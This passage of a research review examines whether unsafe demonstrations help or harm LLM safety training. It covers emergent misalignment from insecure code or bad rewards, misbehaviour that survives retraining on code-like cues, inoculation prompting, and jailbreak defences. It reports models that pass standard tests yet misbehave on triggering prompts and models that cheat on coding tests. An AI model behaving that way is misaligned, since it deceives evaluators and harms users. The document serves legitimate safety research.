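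Truthfulness could also decline without other behaviour getting worse. In 13 runs, models trained on insecure code scored significantly lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Results on the main test of misalignment worsened significantly in seven runs. In two of the 13, truthfulness fell before the model had learned more than 6% of the coding task, so stopping training early enough to prevent the drop would have meant learning almost none of the task.

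### Larger models and small experiments

With insecure code, only open models above 200 billion parameters became misaligned in both runs. The correlation between model size and the severity of misalignment was 0.67 with insecure code and 0.90 with medical advice. The code result depends mainly on a few very large models. 200 billion parameters is not a general threshold, since Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

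The models that began with the best alignment scores tended to lose the most. This may be only because their scores had more room to fall, or because these models were more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

Both results matter for anyone applying the TARS advice to a larger model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model might imitate some unsafe traces with no visible side effects, while a model a hundred times larger, trained on the same traces, might pick up a broader tendency that an experiment on the small model would not reveal.

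### What later training removes

Some of the damage is easy to undo. Wang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

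On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour decreased, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on good answers in another area had reduced the spread of the bad habit more than it reduced the habit itself.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated this kind of repair with up to 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest answers. Even then, a model could pass the standard tests and still misbehave on prompts with code-like cues. The two results are consistent if later training mostly teaches a model how to behave on prompts like those in the new data. More of the same data then wouldn't necessarily remove the old behaviour on other prompts.

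RL can have the same limitation. Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found context-dependent misalignment in a model after it had gone through RL from human feedback. This is the closest evidence here to training on unsafe demonstrations and then using RL to reward good behaviour. The finding also fits Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini models, where most safety-related behaviour was in place after SFT and hardly changed afterwards.

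A bad reward can produce emergent misalignment without any bad demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate advice, it became broadly misaligned, and a version without safety training became considerably more so. Prior safety training had made little difference with SFT. They suggest that the initial model matters more in RL because it generates its own training text. If so, starting RL from a deliberately harmful model, as Kim and colleagues proposed for future research, would make it very important to get the reward right.

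### Toxic text in pretraining

The most direct argument that bad data can help comes from pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. They kept the amount of clean web text fixed and varied the share of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, from zero to 25%. They expected the toxic text to make the finished model easier to control.

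Their reasoning concerns how a model represents ideas internally. A network has more concepts to represent than it has separate dimensions, so concepts share directions. Li and colleagues measure how entangled concept *i* is by comparing its direction *v<sub>i</sub>* with those of all the others:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here each *v* has length one, so the measure runs from 0, when a concept has its own direction, to 1, when it shares a direction fully with another concept. In a tiny test model, a concept became less entangled as it appeared more often in the data. If the same is true of toxicity, a developer can suppress it with less damage to other concepts. In the larger models, simple classifiers detected toxicity from internal activity slightly more accurately when the model had trained on 4chan.

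Li and colleagues then used activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen concept as it generates text. The table compares models trained with and without 10% toxic data, before and after weak steering. Lower is better in every column, and the last column measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text.

| Model | Toxicity on Toxigen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
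|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean data, steered | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic data | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic data, steered | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |

The toxic data made the untreated model worse but improved the steered model, with almost the same loss of general ability. The benefit shrank when the share of toxic data rose above 10%. The toxic data also helped when the researchers replaced steering with further training. With direct preference optimisation, toxicity on Toxigen was 27.5 with the toxic data and 38.9 without it. The difference was much smaller with ordinary SFT, at 37.6 against 39.3.

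These are good reasons not to assume that filtering pretraining data always helps, but weaker reasons to put unsafe answers in demonstrations. Learning to predict what forum users write can teach a model to recognise abuse without teaching it that an assistant should be abusive, whereas a demonstration presents the unsafe text as the assistant's own answer. Li and colleagues also studied toxic language, which is relatively easy to detect, in a small model without RL. And if emergent misalignment draws on characters in the pretraining data, a clearer internal representation of bad behaviour could make that behaviour easier to trigger as well as to suppress.

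### Showing a fault, correcting it or labelling it

A demonstration can use unsafe text in several ways. The text can be the final answer, or it can be a draft followed by the reasons for rejecting it. Training can also label the text, so that the model learns that it is bad or belongs only to a special situation. Ordinary SFT on unfiltered traces treats unsafe final answers the same as good ones.

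The Answer-Then-Check method is built around corrections. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, wanted to defend against jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that the model doesn't recognise it. Their idea is that the harm is often easier to spot in an answer than in the question. Each demonstration has three parts:

1. A short summary of the answer that the user seems to want, even if it would be unsafe.
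2. A check of this summary against safety policies.
3. A normal answer if the summary passes, and usually a refusal if it fails.

The user sees only the third part. About 35,000 of the 80,000 demonstrations respond to harmful requests. For these, the researchers generated drafts with a model that had no safety training and kept only the unsafe drafts. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs at a low learning rate of 0.000005. On one set of jailbreak tests, the share of safe responses rose from 50% to 90%, and the model also refused fewer harmless requests. Its average on three tests of general ability fell from 61.9% to 59.8%.

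The unsafe drafts themselves may have contributed only a little. Answer-Then-Check scored 93.3% on two attacks, compared with 90.0% for the researchers' own version of an OpenAI method that reasons about safety policies without first drafting an answer. Most of the protection could therefore come from learning to check. This took very little data, since 500 demonstrations gave a second model a safety score of 0.89 on four tests, against 0.94 for the full set, although the researchers trained for 15 epochs on the smaller set.

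Cao and colleagues also tried RL that rewarded safe summaries as well as safe final answers. This raised Llama's score on jailbreak tests from 90% to 99%, and two judges that played no part in the reward also rated the model as very safe. The summaries became safe too, so by the end the method no longer depended on unsafe drafts. The tests covered jailbreaks, needless refusals, general ability and sensitive requests. They did not include the unrelated questions used to detect emergent misalignment, so imitating the drafts may have had side effects that the tests missed.

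### Using the training signal as a label

Another way to label an unsafe answer is to train the model away from it. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, combined 20,000 ordinary demonstrations with up to 1,000 unsafe responses that the model itself had written after basic instruction training. SFT imitated the ordinary demonstrations as usual. For the unsafe responses, training instead minimised

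$$-\sum_t \Big\| e_{y_t} - \sum_v \pi(v)\,e_v \Big\|^2$$

where *e<sub>v</sub>* is a list of numbers representing the meaning of token *v*, and *y<sub>t</sub>* is the next token of the unsafe response. The second term is the average meaning of the tokens the model expects to write. The minus sign means that training moves this average away from the unsafe token. A simpler penalty on the exact token could leave its probability free to move to a synonym.

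With only 100 unsafe responses, Llama 7B gave harmful answers to 5 of 518 test prompts, compared with 55 with the simpler penalty and 80 after ordinary SFT on 100 safe responses. An unsafe example can therefore be very useful if training teaches the model to avoid it, but this result doesn't support imitating unsafe examples. The method also had the usual drawback that models refused more harmless prompts as they became safer, at about the same rate as models trained on refusals.

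### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting puts the label in the prompt. A developer training a model on demonstrations of cheating on coding tests might add a sentence to the prompt saying that cheating is allowed for this task, then leave it out when people use the model. The model still learns to imitate the cheating, but it can learn to associate the cheating with the permission.

The SFT formula may explain why this can reduce the spread. Training raises a demonstrated token's score in proportion to 1 minus its current probability. If the model gives a bad token a probability of 1% without the added sentence and 60% with it, that factor falls from 0.99 to 0.40. Because the added sentence already makes the behaviour much more likely, training is less likely to change the model's general character.

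Schreiber and Goldstein cite a reduction in misalignment from about 20% to 3% on GPT-4.1-mini. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the label can itself trigger misbehavior. Models that showed no misalignment on standard tests misbehaved when the prompt contained the inoculation sentence, an innocent sentence of similar form, or even a sentence with the opposite meaning. They also found that the educational framing, which had seemed harmless in the original experiment, left GPT-4.1 misaligned when test prompts mentioned an educational purpose.

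Training on answers from the same model reduced the problem without removing it, as did including reasoning traces. The TARS demonstrations had reasoning traces but came from a different model.

Inoculation also undermines the purpose of including unsafe demonstrations before RL. If it succeeds, the model rarely behaves unsafely on ordinary prompts, so RL no longer gets the varied attempts that those demonstrations were meant to produce. Adding the permission to RL prompts will lead to more unsafe attempts, but what the model learns from the reward may then apply mainly when the permission is present.

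### Learning from the model's own answers

A developer can avoid much of this by not training the model to imitate outside traces. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT on several collections of safety demonstrations with RL from the original model. The RL used the prompts from one of these collections, STAR-1, and a general reward model scored the reasoning and answer together.

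| Model and training | Safety on AttaQ | Safety on AIR-Bench | AIME 2024 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled model, 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 42.6% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 67.6% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7% |
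| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2% |

RL was the safest option for both models, but its lead over STAR-1 was fairly small. The difference between the two sets of demonstrations, STAR-1 and SafeChain, was larger. SafeChain's traces were selected to be safe, yet training on them made Qwen3-8B less safe. STAR-1 made the DeepSeek model much safer but raised the AttaQ score of Granite, an IBM model, by only 0.02. Outside demonstrations can therefore fail even without unsafe content, perhaps because they don't suit the model imitating them.

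RL also reduced variety in the model's reasoning more selectively than SFT did. Jia and colleagues measured entropy at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a model often reconsiders. On unsafe prompts, where a firm decision was useful, entropy fell from 0.24 to 0.12 after SFT and to 0.09 after RL. On mathematics, where problems needed more variety, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT but only to 3.00 after RL.

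Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, use the model as its own teacher. The teacher is a frozen copy that receives an extra instruction *c*, which encourages refusal on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless ones. The student writes an answer *y* without the instruction, and training reduces the difference between the two at every token:

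$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid c,\,x,\,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here *π*<sub>0</sub> is the teacher and *π<sub>θ</sub>* is the student. If the student starts to comply with a harmful request, the teacher can show it what to write from that point. The student learns to recover from its own mistake without imitating someone else's. Most of the correction falls within the first 30 tokens, where the student commits to helping or refusing, whereas SFT spreads the correction over the whole response.

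The method needs an instruction that makes the teacher safer. Fu and colleagues tried 30 and chose the one that most often turned an unsafe response into a safe one. In tests with three models, instructions that did this more often also produced safer students. The next table shows results averaged over five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The safety score combines harmful answers with needless refusals.

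| Training | Safety score | Mathematics, science and coding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SFT on another model's safe traces (SafeChain) | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| SFT on the model's own safe traces | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| Self-distillation on the student's attempts | 89.7 | 67.9 |

The biggest improvement in safety came from switching to the model's own traces. Learning from fresh attempts then preserved most of the model's reasoning ability. The last two methods also used different instructions to produce safe behaviour, so the search for a better instruction may account for some of the final gain. Against PAIR, an attack that keeps revising its prompt, self-distillation did worse than SFT on the model's own traces for three of the five models.

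The two studies show that a developer can often improve safety without imitating any unsafe answers. Neither study runs RL after its SFT stage, so they don't show which demonstrations produce the best starting policy.

### What the extra variety is worth

Unsafe demonstrations could still help RL if a model's answers are too uniform. If SFT raises the rate of unsafe answers to one kind of prompt from 1% to 20%, the share of eight-answer groups containing both safe and unsafe answers rises from about 8% to 83%. But much of the extra learning will go into removing behaviour that SFT added.

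A developer can get mixed groups more safely by looking for prompts on which the model already fails some of the time, as the TARS recipe did. When safe answers are rare, adding unsafe demonstrations would make them rarer, so varied safe demonstrations should help more.

The risk also depends on what the reward covers. A reward for the final answer alone, as in TARS, misses unsafe reasoning. Jia and colleagues found that a DeepSeek reasoning model's full responses, including the reasoning, were clearly less safe than its final answers. Scoring both the reasoning and the final answer helps, as in the RL version of Answer-Then-Check, but not for kinds of prompts that never appear in RL.

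### What to measure before and after RL

Before training, a developer can use the method in *Alignment Forecasting*, which has a model read each demonstration and judge whether training on many like it would contribute to emergent misalignment. This is more useful than searching for banned content, since insecure code and subtly wrong advice can look innocent. After SFT, the developer can measure how many groups of attempts contain both safe and unsafe responses, separately for harmful, ambiguous and harmless prompts.

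The developer should also compare the model with one trained on safe answers to the same prompts, using questions unrelated to the training data. Some versions of those questions should contain cues from the demonstrations, such as their format, topic or typical opening. The developer should score reasoning and final answers separately. If the developer has access to the model's internals, features linked to bad characters could give an earlier warning, as they did when only 5% of the data was bad.

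Repeating the same tests after RL would show whether the reward removed a behaviour or only confined it to certain prompts. The tests should also check for needless refusals, and they need enough answers per question to catch rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on a question 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 answers will include no misbehaviour, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

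A single average can hide a lot. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment on some individual questions fell as the share of insecure code increased, although the overall rate rose. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore scores behaviours separately and checks how far the results depend on the cutoffs for calling an answer misaligned. It also adjusts for how often the original model already misbehaved. If the original rate is *r* and the new rate is *r*′, the adjusted change is

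$$\frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 20% to 28% and a rise from 60% to 64% both give 0.1, because each is a tenth of the gap between the starting rate and 100%. The raw rates are still worth reporting, since the first rise adds twice as many bad answers as the second.
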